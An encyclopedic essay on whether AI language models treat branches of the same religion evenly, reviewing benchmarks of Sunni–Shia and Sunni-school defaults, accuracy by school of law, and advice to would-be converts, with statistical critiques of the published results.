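# Religious bias in AI systems: should models be neutral between denominations of the same religion?

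## Denominations, and what bias between them means

A denomination is an organised or self-identified branch of a religion, such as Sunni or Shia Islam, or Catholic or Protestant Christianity. An AI system is biased between denominations when it treats branches of the same religion unequally without justification. This bias arises in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. People now ask these chatbots how to pray, what a verse means and whether a marriage is valid, and the answers to many such questions differ between denominations.

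Muslim schools of law, or madhhabs, differ on where to put the hands while standing in prayer. Most Sunni Muslims fold the right hand over the left, but Hanafis fold them below the navel and Shafi'is between the navel and the chest. Malikis usually let their arms hang at their sides, a practice common in North and West Africa. Most Shia Muslims follow the Ja'fari school and also let their arms hang, and many Ja'fari jurists hold that deliberately folding the hands as part of the rite invalidates the prayer. So when a recent convert types "how do I hold my hands when I pray?", the right answer depends on which school they follow, and they have not mentioned it.

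A model can respond in roughly five ways. It can present one posture as what Islam teaches, or attribute that posture to those who teach it ("in the Hanafi school"). It can also list several postures with their schools, ask which community the convert has joined, or decline and suggest asking an imam.

Each option has a drawback. "Islam says" is the shortest answer, and a Hanafi will find nothing wrong with it, but a Shia convert gets the wrong posture and no hint that another exists. Attributing the posture to a school takes four words and hints that there are others, but the model still has to choose which school to name. A full list suits a student of comparative religion but may leave a beginner with three postures and no way to choose. Asking for the user's denomination takes one more message, and a Shia user in a country that persecutes Shia may not want to reply. Declining to answer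 treats all denominations equally but helps nobody. A model's default answer is whatever it does when the user hasn't stated a denomination, and most of the argument about denominational fairness is about defaults.

Models face this choice very often. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026) reported an analysis by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, covering September 2025 to September 2026. ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week. Islam accounted for 45% of them (more than 31 million) and Christianity for 34% (nearly 24 million), followed by Hinduism at 4%, Judaism at 2% and Buddhism at 1%. About 22 million requests a week concerned the study of religious texts, and another 16 million concerned practices and holidays, which would include the question about hands.

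These figures count topics and do not show who was asking. Some of the requests may come from people learning about a faith other than their own, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out. The shares are also reported only for whole religions. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. Shia Muslims could ask the same, since the reported figures do not show how many of the 31 million requests about Islam concerned Shia practice.

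In a passage quoted by The Christian Post, OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". That principle is easy to accept when the question is whether God exists, but harder to follow when it is where Muslims place their hands in prayer. A default answer that presents one school's posture as Islam's settles a disputed point for the reader, whatever OpenAI intended.

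### Three kinds of disagreement

How much a one-sided answer matters depends on how the parties to a disagreement regard each other.

Both sides accept some differences as legitimate. The four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) disagree on hundreds of points of ritual, contract and family law, but each regards the others as sound traditions of reasoning from the same sources. A Hanafi who sees a Maliki praying with arms at the sides still considers the prayer valid. If a model gives a Maliki the Hanafi rule, it misinforms that person about their own school, but the rule is not one their scholars condemn.

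In other disputes, each side thinks the other is wrong. When Muhammad died in 632, leadership passed to his companion Abu Bakr. Sunnis hold that the community chose him rightly. Shia Muslims hold that Muhammad had already designated Ali, his cousin and son-in-law, and that the leadership belonged to Ali and his descendants. Christians have a comparable dispute over the pope. The Catholic Church teaches that he has full authority over the whole Church and, under defined conditions, teaches without error. Orthodox Christians grant him at most a primacy of honour, and Protestants reject the Catholic claim altogether. Even careful wording can seem to favour one side. "Abu Bakr succeeded Muhammad" is true as a report of who held power, but a reader can easily take it to mean that he was the rightful successor.

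People also dispute whether some groups belong to a religion at all, such as whether Latter-day Saints are Christians or Ahmadis are Muslims. One side holds that the group is not a denomination of the religion, and so that fairness between denominations does not apply to it.

A single question can fall under more than one of these headings. Hanafis and Malikis treat where to place the hands in prayer as a tolerated difference between schools, but for a strict Ja'fari jurist, the Hanafi posture can affect whether the prayer is valid. A model that lists every posture under "scholars differ" describes the disagreement among Sunnis accurately but understates the one with the Ja'fari jurist.

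### Where a model's leaning comes from

The first source of bias is the training text. Developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, so the model easily produces phrasing that is common in them. Roughly nine in ten Muslims are Sunni. If most English pages on Muslim prayer describe Sunni practice without labelling it, the model will most likely do the same when a question doesn't name a denomination, even if nobody intended that. The mix of training text also depends on who writes online and in which languages, not only on how many believers each denomination has.

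Developers then train the model further, either by having people mark the better of two answers or by rewarding answers that fit the company's written principles. This stage can strengthen or weaken a default. The model will learn to give one posture if raters like short, confident replies, but to list several or send the user to a cleric if a written principle calls for caution about religion.

How much each stage contributes is uncertain. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of AI-generated financial advice, traces religious bias to imbalances in both the data and the later training. The best quantitative clue comes from *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told 20 models that a user felt drawn from one religious group to another, covering all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, and had a further model score each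 reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Differences between models in overall encouragement accounted for 14.8% of the variation in scores, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions accounted for another 21.1%. The researchers thought raw training text alone was unlikely to produce so large a share, and inferred that later training plays a crucial role.

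The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, reasoned the same way in its *AI Christian Benchmark*, a test of seven AI platforms. It described the platforms' technology and training data as similar, and suspected that the wide gaps in their results came from decisions by the companies' alignment teams, the staff who shape a model's behaviour.

Both inferences assume that the companies start from much the same text, which may not be true. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) suggest that the readiness of xAI's model Grok to mention religion could come from posts on the social network X, where religion comes up constantly in argument. They also suggest that Grok may simply lack the caution of other models, which would point back to later training. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing one model before and after its later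 training, but not by comparing finished products.

The remaining influences act after training. A company that builds a product on a model (the operator) gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt. The operator of an app for a Shia seminary can tell the model to answer by Ja'fari law. That leaning is deliberate, and it shouldn't surprise users if the app is clearly labelled. Users also supply cues, such as a name, a language, a city or an earlier message. Someone who asks about a *turbah*, the small clay tablet on which many Shia rest the forehead in prayer, has more or less stated a denomination. Reading such cues can spare the user a question, but it can also lead to biased answers. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), as summarised by Israelsen and colleagues, found that common Muslim names in a prompt still triggered implicit bias in models whose developers had trained away the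 explicit kind.

Israelsen and colleagues excluded these later influences by using no system prompts, user profiles or chat history, so the leanings they measured came from training. For the same reason, their results are a weak guide to what a person with months of saved conversations will see.

### Disparity, bias and harm

A disparity is a measured difference in how a model treats two denominations, whether or not the difference is justified. Bias is a disparity without adequate justification. Tests have found many disparities, but measurement alone cannot establish whether they amount to bias.

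Israelsen and colleagues note that some religions do not accept new members, so a model that discourages a would-be convert may be giving accurate information. Religions also differ in how much commitment they demand and how joining affects family life. For these reasons, the researchers do not call the asymmetries they found bias. They also take no position on whether a model should encourage conversion or urge caution, since it could do either consistently across religions. They are interested in models that urge caution about leaving one faith but encourage leaving another.

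The same reasoning applies between denominations. Suppose a model writes longer answers about Catholic church law than about Baptist church law. The difference has an obvious explanation, because the Catholic Church has two codes of law, one for the Latin Church, with 1,752 canons, and one for the Eastern Churches, while Baptist congregations govern themselves. Now suppose a model presents the Sunni account of the succession to Muhammad as history but introduces the Shia account with "Shia believe". Both accounts combine reported events with a judgement about who had the right to lead, so it is hard to justify labelling only one as belief.

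Many cases are less clear than these. A Sunni default will be right for most Muslims who ask, because most Muslims are Sunni, but it will be wrong for Shia users nearly every time the two branches differ. Whether being right for the majority justifies those errors is a question of fairness that counting adherents can't settle.

Researchers commonly explain what is wrong with a bias by describing the harm it does. In a 2017 lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, popularised a distinction between allocational and representational harms, drawing on work with Solon Barocas and others. An allocational harm occurs when a system withholds a good, such as a loan or a job, from members of a group, and a representational harm occurs when it demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group. In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues applied the distinction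 to language technology in a review of 146 papers on "bias" in such systems. They found that many of the papers never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or whom it harmed.

A recruitment tool that ranks an applicant lower because her CV mentions a Shia charity does allocational harm. So does a chatbot that drafts sermons for one church but refuses to do so for another. An answer that presents one denomination's view as what "Islam says" does representational harm to Muslims whose tradition teaches otherwise, and so does describing Shia practice only as a list of departures from Sunni practice. When chatbots handle religious questions, the harm they risk is mostly representational, which is harder to count because no one is denied something concrete, such as a loan.

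Subtle bias may still be serious. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Kristen Jones and others, which found that subtle discrimination can do at least as much harm as overt discrimination. One explanation is that people can blame the other person when prejudice is open, but may blame themselves when it is subtle. The meta-analysis covers discrimination between people, so its findings may not carry over to a slanted paragraph from a chatbot. Israelsen and colleagues call for research on how users respond.

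Leaving a group out is an especially hard harm to identify, because most answers rightly leave most things out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on a set of 2026 tests whose researchers propose calibration as the target, meaning that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant to a question without assuming that the user wants them. By that standard, a reply that omits the Ja'fari posture has left out something relevant if the question was about prayer, but not if it was about tax returns.

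### Earlier research on bias between religions

Research on religious bias in language models began with whole religions. In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou tested OpenAI's GPT-3 by having it complete a sentence that began with two Muslims walking into a place. According to Israelsen and colleagues, 66% of the completions about Muslims involved terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5% to 15% when the prompt named Christians, Jews, Buddhists or others. Abid and colleagues also had the model complete analogies and write stories, and found negative stereotypes of Jews as well as Muslims.

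Religion then became a standard category in general bias tests such as StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and BOLD, alongside race and gender, but it seldom became the main subject. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) observed that most work on religion in language research dealt with hate speech and stereotypes, and that researchers had long used the Bible chiefly as a convenient source of translated text. A 2026 survey by Walter Reade, Sheryl Carty and Nancy Fulda, *Religious Bias in LLMs Is Significantly Understudied*, finds that few papers examine models' treatment of religion in any depth. Carty and Fulda also worked on the conversion study, so they have an interest in the gap they describe, but *When Personalization Becomes Bias* independently calls the literature "scant".

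There is even less work on denominations. The conversion study is one of the few that can compare branches of a religion, because its 14 groups include Sunni and Shia Muslims, and Catholics, Evangelicals and Mainline Protestants. It treats Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism as one group each. Israelsen and colleagues left out Eastern Orthodox Christians and the historically Black Protestant churches so that Christian groups would not dominate the comparisons, and they list finer denominational divisions as a subject for future research.

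## What tests of language models have found

The few tests that compare denominations measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the others. Some make the model choose between the answers of different branches, which reveals its default. One names a school of law and checks whether the model knows that school's rule. The conversion study looks at how models advise people who are thinking of changing religion.

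### Sunni or Shia by default

In *SectEval*, Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lean Sunni or Shia. They gave 15 models 88 questions in English and Hindi, each with one Sunni answer and one Shia answer, and counted how often the models chose each. One question asks how Muslims should hold their hands in prayer, where the Shia answer is open hands and the Sunni answer is folded hands. Others ask who had the right to lead after Muhammad, or whether all his companions were just. The models had no option for saying that Muslims disagree.

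In English, the models split almost evenly between Sunni and Shia answers. The strongest leanings were 57% Sunni (Gemma-3-4b and Llama-3.2-3B) and 56.5% Shia (Llama-4-Scout). In Hindi, most models leaned Sunni. DeepSeek-V3 chose the Shia answer 56.2% of the time in English but the Sunni answer 59.7% of the time in Hindi, and GPT-4o's leaning also reversed. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that a user could get "completely different religious advice" by changing languages. They also tested the models with step-by-step reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of Sunni answers for six of the models.

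| Model | English | Hindi | English, reasoning first | Hindi, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 55.8 | 65.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 50.4 | 45.3 | 62.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 43.5 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 58.0 |

Most of the leanings in the first two columns are too small to establish with 88 questions. A model equally likely to give a Sunni or Shia answer to each question would still rarely have a Sunni share of exactly 50%, just as 88 coin tosses rarely give exactly 44 heads. The standard error of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 88), or about 5.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such a model's results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, or between 39.6% and 60.4%. All 15 English results are inside that range, so none is good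 evidence of a leaning. In Hindi, DeepSeek-V3's 59.7% is also inside it, Qwen2.5-7B's 60.8% is barely outside, and Llama-3.2-3B's 75% is far outside.

Pooling several runs would not help much, because it would even out the randomness in a model's replies but the test would still cover only 88 of the many questions that divide Sunnis and Shia. Maheshwari and colleagues do not mention repeated runs. Their percentages also don't quite fit 88 questions, since 50 answers out of 89 is 56.2%, but no whole number of answers out of 88 gives that figure.

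The change between languages needs a different test, because each model answered the same questions in both. McNemar's test ignores the questions where the answer stayed the same and checks whether the changes ran mostly in one direction. For DeepSeek-V3, Maheshwari and colleagues report that 14 answers changed from Shia to Sunni in Hindi and 19 changed from Sunni to Shia. These counts give a net move of five answers towards Shia, which is not statistically significant. They contradict the headline percentages, which imply a net move of about 14 answers towards Sunni. The researchers describe the changes in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as more random than consistently biased, yet they name these two models in their abstract as examples of the switch.

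Three models shifted significantly at the usual 5% level. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B moved towards Sunni answers in Hindi, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved towards Shia ones. With 15 models, chance alone would produce at least one such shift about half the time, though three would be unusual. Some of the shifts may therefore be real, but the test can't show which, because none remains significant under the Bonferroni correction (dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests).

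The questions also have problems. The Shia answer is option A in all four printed examples, and the researchers do not mention shuffling the order. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so a bias towards option A would look like a Shia leaning. The question about hands in prayer counts open hands as Shia, although most Malikis, who are Sunni, also pray that way. Another question gives "Quran + Imam" as the Shia basis of law, although Ja'fari jurists also rely on the Sunnah, the record of Muhammad's words and example. A model might reject that answer because it misdescribes Shia law.

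When the models reasoned before answering, all 15 leaned Sunni in English, nine of them by more than sampling error would explain. DeepSeek-V3's answers went from 56.2% Shia to 56.2% Sunni. If reasoning makes models less likely to favor the first option, the apparent Shia leaning in English may come partly from the order of the options, though the published results cannot confirm this.

Answers that split evenly overall can also lean in opposite directions on different topics. Averaged over the 15 models, English answers on history and faith were 62.2% Shia, while answers on fasting, pilgrimage and marriage were 58% Sunni in English and 66.4% Sunni in Hindi. A user who asks mainly about ritual would therefore see a different leaning from one who asks about history. These figures are also rough, because the 88 questions were spread over five topics.

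### When the user names a country

Adding one sentence about the user had a much larger effect than changing the language. Maheshwari and colleagues added "I am from [country]", using three countries with Shia majorities (Iran, Iraq and Bahrain) and three with Sunni majorities (Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Pakistan). In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the Sunni answer 9.1% of the time for Iran and 64.4% of the time for Saudi Arabia. That 55-point gap is far larger than its margin of error of about 12 points. Grok-4-fast had an even larger gap in Hindi, from 8.9% to 80%.

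Other models' answers barely changed with the user's country. In Hindi, Llama-3.2-3B gave the Sunni answer 77.8% of the time to a user from Iran and 80% of the time to one from Saudi Arabia. In English, Llama-4-Scout gave it between 27.3% and 44.1% of the time for all six countries.

When a model adapts its answers to the user's country, most Iranians and most Saudis get the answer of their own branch of Islam without being asked which branch they follow. But Iran has millions of Sunni citizens and Saudi Arabia has a Shia minority, and the adaptation makes them less likely to get the answer of theirs. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Sunni answers 54.1% of the time when the prompt named no country, but only 9.1% of the time when the user mentioned being from Iran.

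The country effect is the study's most robust finding, but it comes from tests of old models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test GPT-5 or other models from its time.

### Preference among the four Sunni schools

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models favor particular schools of Sunni Islam. In early 2026, the researchers tested 26 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their benchmark of 10,013 questions in Arabic included 800 with four options, each the ruling of a different Sunni school. The prompt did not name the schools, and the researchers shuffled the options.

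A model with no bias would choose each school about 25% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi bias comes from training text from the Gulf, where they believe Hanafi law predominates. This is doubtful because Saudi Arabia and Qatar officially follow the Hanbali school, and Hanafis are most numerous in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

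With 800 questions, the sampling error on each share is only about 3 points, so departures of 7 or 10 points should be unmistakable. Yet the researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5 shows a significant preference after correction for 26 tests. The arithmetic does not support this. A chi-squared test takes the difference between the actual and expected number of answers for each school, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. GPT-5.1 gave about 285 Hanbali answers (35.6%) against an expected 200, which contributes 36. The other 515 answers add at least 12, the amount if they split equally among the remaining schools, so the total is at least 48.

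The corrected threshold is about 15. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds it with a total of 16.06, so GPT-5.1 should exceed it easily. A model that chose the Hanafi ruling 32% of the time should also exceed it, because its total would be at least 21. GPT-5.1 could fall short only if the test used fewer than about 250 of its answers. Either the percentages or the tests must contain an error, and if the percentages are right, several models have a clear preference.

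The meaning of a model's preference for one school also depends on how the answer options differ. In an example from Abdelaal and colleagues, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options, which are worded slightly differently from one another. A model that takes the majority view has to choose among these three, and its choice may reflect the wording more than the school. Questions like this one can therefore detect a preference for the Hanafi school, but they can't reliably detect a preference for one of the others.

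The researchers also used language models to extract the rulings from a single encyclopedia and write the questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the 4,000 questions on Islamic law and approved 207. Two of the three the professor rejected outright attributed a ruling to the wrong school. That error rate is low enough for a test of general knowledge and could not by itself produce a skew as large as GPT-5.1's.

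More accurate models tended to choose more evenly among the schools, and Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may reduce the skew. The correlation between accuracy and skew is moderate (−0.38), however, and GPT-5.1 chose unevenly despite having the sixth-highest accuracy overall.

### Accuracy when the user names a school

A model's default would matter less if users could override it by naming their school. In their 2025 paper *Sacred or Synthetic*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues tested how well this works, using a benchmark called FiqhQA. They drew 120 questions on worship and family law from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked six models for each Sunni school's ruling, in English and Arabic. One question concerns the funeral prayer for a person whose body is elsewhere, which Shafi'is and Hanbalis prescribe but Hanafis and Malikis do not. The models wrote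 their own answers, and GPT-4o graded each against a reference answer as wrong, partly correct or fully correct.

The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. Fanar is a model from Qatar that specialises in Arabic and English.

| Model and language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
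| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 26 | 28 | 17 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31 | 29 | 28 | 23 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but a Maliki who asked it a question in English got a fully correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 56% for a Hanafi. The margin of error on that 19-point gap is about 12 points, so the gap is probably real. Atif and colleagues' figures also show Gemini doing worse for Malikis than for Hanafis, by 16 points in English and 14 in Arabic, although they write that Gemini did not share GPT-4o's disparity. Malikis got the least accurate answers from both models, so naming a school did not give every user the same quality of answer.

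The researchers suspect that Hanafi material is more plentiful online, for instance on IslamQA.org. Their benchmark could also be part of the cause. They know the Hanafi school best, and they corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. If this made the Hanafi reference answers more accurate, a correct Maliki reply is more likely than a correct Hanafi one to lose marks because the reference is faulty. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o scored lower on Hanafi law (75.9%) than on Hanbali law (83.7%) when Abdelaal and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions in Arabic.

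The language of the question affected accuracy about as much as the school of law did. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, even though Atif and colleagues wrote the questions in Arabic first. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human checkers less closely in Arabic, so some of the drop may come from the grading.

The same study tested whether models would abstain rather than answer wrongly. The researchers prompted the three best models to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for mistakes. Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o answered every English question and got about 45% of them wrong. A stricter prompt raised Fanar's abstention rate to 84% in Arabic, but its rate in English was only 4%.

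Abstention could itself be uneven if a model answered Hanafis but declined to answer Malikis. Atif and colleagues report abstention rates only by language, not by school. They used 12 questions per school in each language, so a single reply would change a school's rate in that language by about 8 percentage points.

### Advice to people changing religion

In their conversion study, Israelsen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in spring 2026. Testing 20 models on 182 ordered pairs of groups produced 3,640 replies, each scored for encouragement on the scale from 1 to 7.

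For each model, every group has a joining score, J, and a leaving score, L. J is the average rating of the 13 replies to users who want to join the group, and L is the average for the 13 who want to leave it. If a model averages 5 for joining a church and 3 for leaving it, the difference is +2, and the model favours that church. The researchers measure a model's overall asymmetry by averaging the size of this difference over all 14 groups, whichever way it runs:

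Asymmetry = (|J₁ − L₁| + |J₂ − L₂| + … + |J₁₄ − L₁₄|) / 14

A model would score zero if it encouraged every move equally or discouraged every move equally. Because the formula ignores direction, random differences between replies cannot cancel out, so even a perfectly even-handed model would usually score a little above zero. The asymmetry found in all 20 models is therefore less informative than the similarity of their results for particular groups.

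All 20 models favoured Catholics and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. The discouraging replies often mentioned shunning and failed predictions of the end of the world, but the figures do not show whether such warnings are justified. Israelsen and colleagues do not call any of these asymmetries bias.

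Brigham Young University (BYU), where five of the study's six authors work, was less careful in its news release, which calls the asymmetries biases. The release says Grok's were the strongest, favouring Catholics and Protestants over Jehovah's Witnesses, Baha'is and Hindus. BYU belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are one of the 14 groups in the study. The idea for the consortium that ran the study came from that church, according to Sinai and Synapses, a project on religion and science. The consortium also includes Baptist, Catholic and Jewish universities, and it has published its data, so outsiders can check the results.

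To check the scores, six people from the research group rated 28 replies, four at each point on the scale. Their ratings agreed closely with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) and with those of GPT 5.4, the model that scored all the replies (0.90). GPT 5.4 came within one point of the human consensus in 88% of comparisons. This agreement shows that the scale captures what the team meant by encouragement. However, the raters knew that the subject was bias, and the sample was limited. All four replies with the lowest score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and concerned joining Jehovah's Witnesses, and none of the 28 concerned a move between Sunni and Shia Islam or between Catholic and Protestant Christianity.

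Those moves would be the most informative about denominations. The study includes eight of them: from Sunni to Shia and back, and the six possible moves among Catholics, Evangelicals and Mainline Protestants. (There would be more if the study counted Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as Christians, but it lists them as minority religions.) The eight moves account for 160 of the 3,640 replies. Neither the paper nor its appendices give scores for these moves.

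In the published averages, models were about as willing to encourage people to join Sunni Islam as to leave it, and the same was true of Shia Islam. But the Sunni joining score combines replies to Shia, atheists, Hindus and ten other groups, so it can't show whether models respond to a Sunni drawn to Shia Islam as they do to a Shia drawn to Sunni Islam. Researchers could compare those replies directly in the consortium's data, though the main experiment has only 20 in each direction. Averages across models can also mislead. Buddhism looks evenly treated on average only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

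Some results suggest that comparing how models treat denominations of the same religion would be worthwhile. When a Protestant user was drawn to Orthodox Christianity, GPT 5.4 called it "a serious and meaningful pull" and recommended attending the liturgy and speaking with a priest. When a Protestant was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, it advised caution and suggested reading the testimonies of former members. Israelsen and colleagues chose these replies to illustrate asymmetry, so the replies do not show how common it is. They also found that at least five of the six models they examined most closely gave strongly worded replies, for or against, in 10% or more of the cases involving Mainline Protestants. Fewer than five did so for Catholics or for Evangelicals.

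The researchers also checked whether the results depended on the user's phrasing, for example by using "I have decided" instead of "I am feeling drawn toward". The pattern held, but that check covered only atheists, Catholics, Jehovah's Witnesses and Jews.

### Hostile associations

A model can also treat a denomination badly by associating its members with insults, however much it knows about their teachings. In *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025) tested 23 models for this, using the names of 270 marginalised groups from 25 countries, 22 of them Arab. The groups included religious minorities, and the paper cites Shia Muslims in Egypt as a group that is both small and powerless.

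One experiment tested whether masked language models, an older kind that fills in missing words, gave an insulting sentence about a group a higher probability than a harmless one. Most models were more hostile to marginalised groups than to dominant ones. But on religion, the Arabic models scored high for both, so hostility to minorities did not stand out.

Ahmadis, whom many Muslims do not accept as Muslims, had particularly low hostility scores in the Arab world. Elsafoury and Hartmann think this may be because Arabic news outlets, a major source of training text, rarely cover them. A model trained on little text about a group has few insults to associate with it, but is also unlikely to describe the group's beliefs accurately. The study's generative models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 generation, and the researchers warn that their Arabic list of hurtful words was too short to catch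 much of what those models wrote.

### Gaps in the evidence

AI companies have released newer models since these tests, and the results do not suggest a trend that would help predict how the new models behave. In the test of Sunni schools, Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools, while GPT-5.1, a model of about the same age, showed one of the clearest preferences.

Researchers have studied free-form answers, the kind users read, less than answers to multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions don't let a chatbot qualify its answer or ask a question back. Atif and colleagues and Israelsen and colleagues collected free-form replies, but scored them for accuracy and encouragement, not for whether the model presented one branch's teaching as the whole religion's. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* also used free-form answers, from 27 models, but gave full credit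 for any mention of a religious practice or leader, so referring a Shia user to a Catholic priest would score the same as referring them to an imam.

*When AI Is Your Pastor*, a benchmark of pastoral advice from August 2026, uses a Protestant scheme to sort doctrines into three levels of importance. It changes its marking criteria when a scenario involves a Catholic or Orthodox user, so it can mark an answer by the standards of the user's own church. The different criteria also make scores hard to compare across churches, because a lower score for Catholic scenarios could come from worse answers or from stricter criteria.

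A more direct test would be to give current models questions such as the one about hands in prayer, without naming a school. Researchers could record whether each response presents one rule as Islam's, attributes it to a school, lists several rules or contains a question about which school the user follows. They could then repeat the questions with a denomination named and check whether the answers are accurate.

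The tests also cover religions unevenly. The benchmarks by Abdelaal and colleagues and by Atif and colleagues omit Shia law, although Abdelaal and colleagues plan to add it. They also describe IslamicLegalBench, a 2026 benchmark of legal reasoning with 718 items from seven schools. The conversion study uses one category for all Jews, one for all Hindus and one for all Buddhists, so it cannot detect a preference between branches of those religions. Orthodox Judaism, for example, forbids driving on the Sabbath, while Reform Judaism leaves the decision to the individual. Neither the conversion study nor the tests of Islamic law would reveal that a model answers "Judaism forbids it", which is the same kind of mistake as giving the Hanafi posture as Islam's.

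## The view that models should treat denominations evenly

Researchers who favour even treatment each defend a limited version of it, for different reasons. Maheshwari and colleagues, who compared Sunni and Shia answers, want models to stay theologically consistent across languages and worry that AI will unintentionally suppress minority traditions. They are less clear about what a model should do when it knows the user's country. They criticise models that keep giving Sunni answers to someone from Iran, but they also describe models that adapt as taking sides.

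Abdelaal and colleagues write of "fairness within traditions", but their claim covers only the four Sunni schools. They base it on Sunnis recognising all four as equally valid. That reason doesn't apply between Sunnis and Shia, because each group thinks the other is wrong about who should have led after Muhammad. Treating Sunnis and Shia evenly therefore needs a different justification.

The broadest claim comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), which ran the conversion study. Its researchers are at four religious universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). America Magazine (2026) reported that the consortium presented its first three papers on 26 May 2026, alongside a speech by Gerrit Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. In *Faith, Moral Compass,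 and the Gift of Possibility*, Gong (2026) said that portraying faiths pluralistically "does not privilege one faith tradition over another, or belief over nonbelief", and that it does not seek to convert people or judge between faith claims.

In slides from June, CEFE-AI (2026) likewise denied being a proselytising effort or an arbiter of a "single truth". It described its work as research, benchmarks, a public leaderboard and outreach to AI companies. The slides also suggest things AI could do about religion, such as amplifying the good in it and connecting people to their religious communities. A model that followed these suggestions would favour religion over its absence, even if it treated denominations evenly. That is hard to reconcile with Gong's remark about nonbelief.

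The consortium asks for consistency. Israelsen and colleagues call current behaviour unsatisfactory, though they write that it is "not clear what ideal model behavior in these scenarios should look like". These positions are compatible, because anyone can object when two judges give different sentences for the same crime, even without knowing the right sentence. But the comparison holds only if the cases are alike, and religions may differ in relevant ways. The researchers say only that it seems reasonable to expect consistency towards "the majority of religions".

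### Reporting a consensus that does not exist

One argument for changing how models answer is about accuracy and doesn't require a view on neutrality. Muslims disagree about where to put their hands in prayer, but a reader will take "Islam says to fold them" as a report of what Muslims in general teach. That report is false, and a chatbot that people use for information shouldn't give it. Maheshwari and colleagues describe this error when they ask whether a model gives the Sunni account because it is more common in the training text, "hallucinating a consensus where none exists".

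The premise that Muslims disagree is easy to establish for many questions. Ezieddin Elmahjub and colleagues built *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) from 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years. They note that one question may have several valid answers, depending on a school's method of reasoning.

The premise about what readers understand is easier to attack, because generalisations allow exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, and "Muslims fold their hands in prayer" may be true in the same way, because most do. However, Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman found in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010) that people accept such sentences even when many members of a group are exceptions, but infer that nearly all members fit when they hear one. So a model can write a defensible sentence that still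 gives the reader a false belief. Statements of rules leave less room for exceptions. The Shia school has no rule that worshippers must fold their hands, so a Shia woman who prays with her arms at her sides is not an exception to a rule of her religion.

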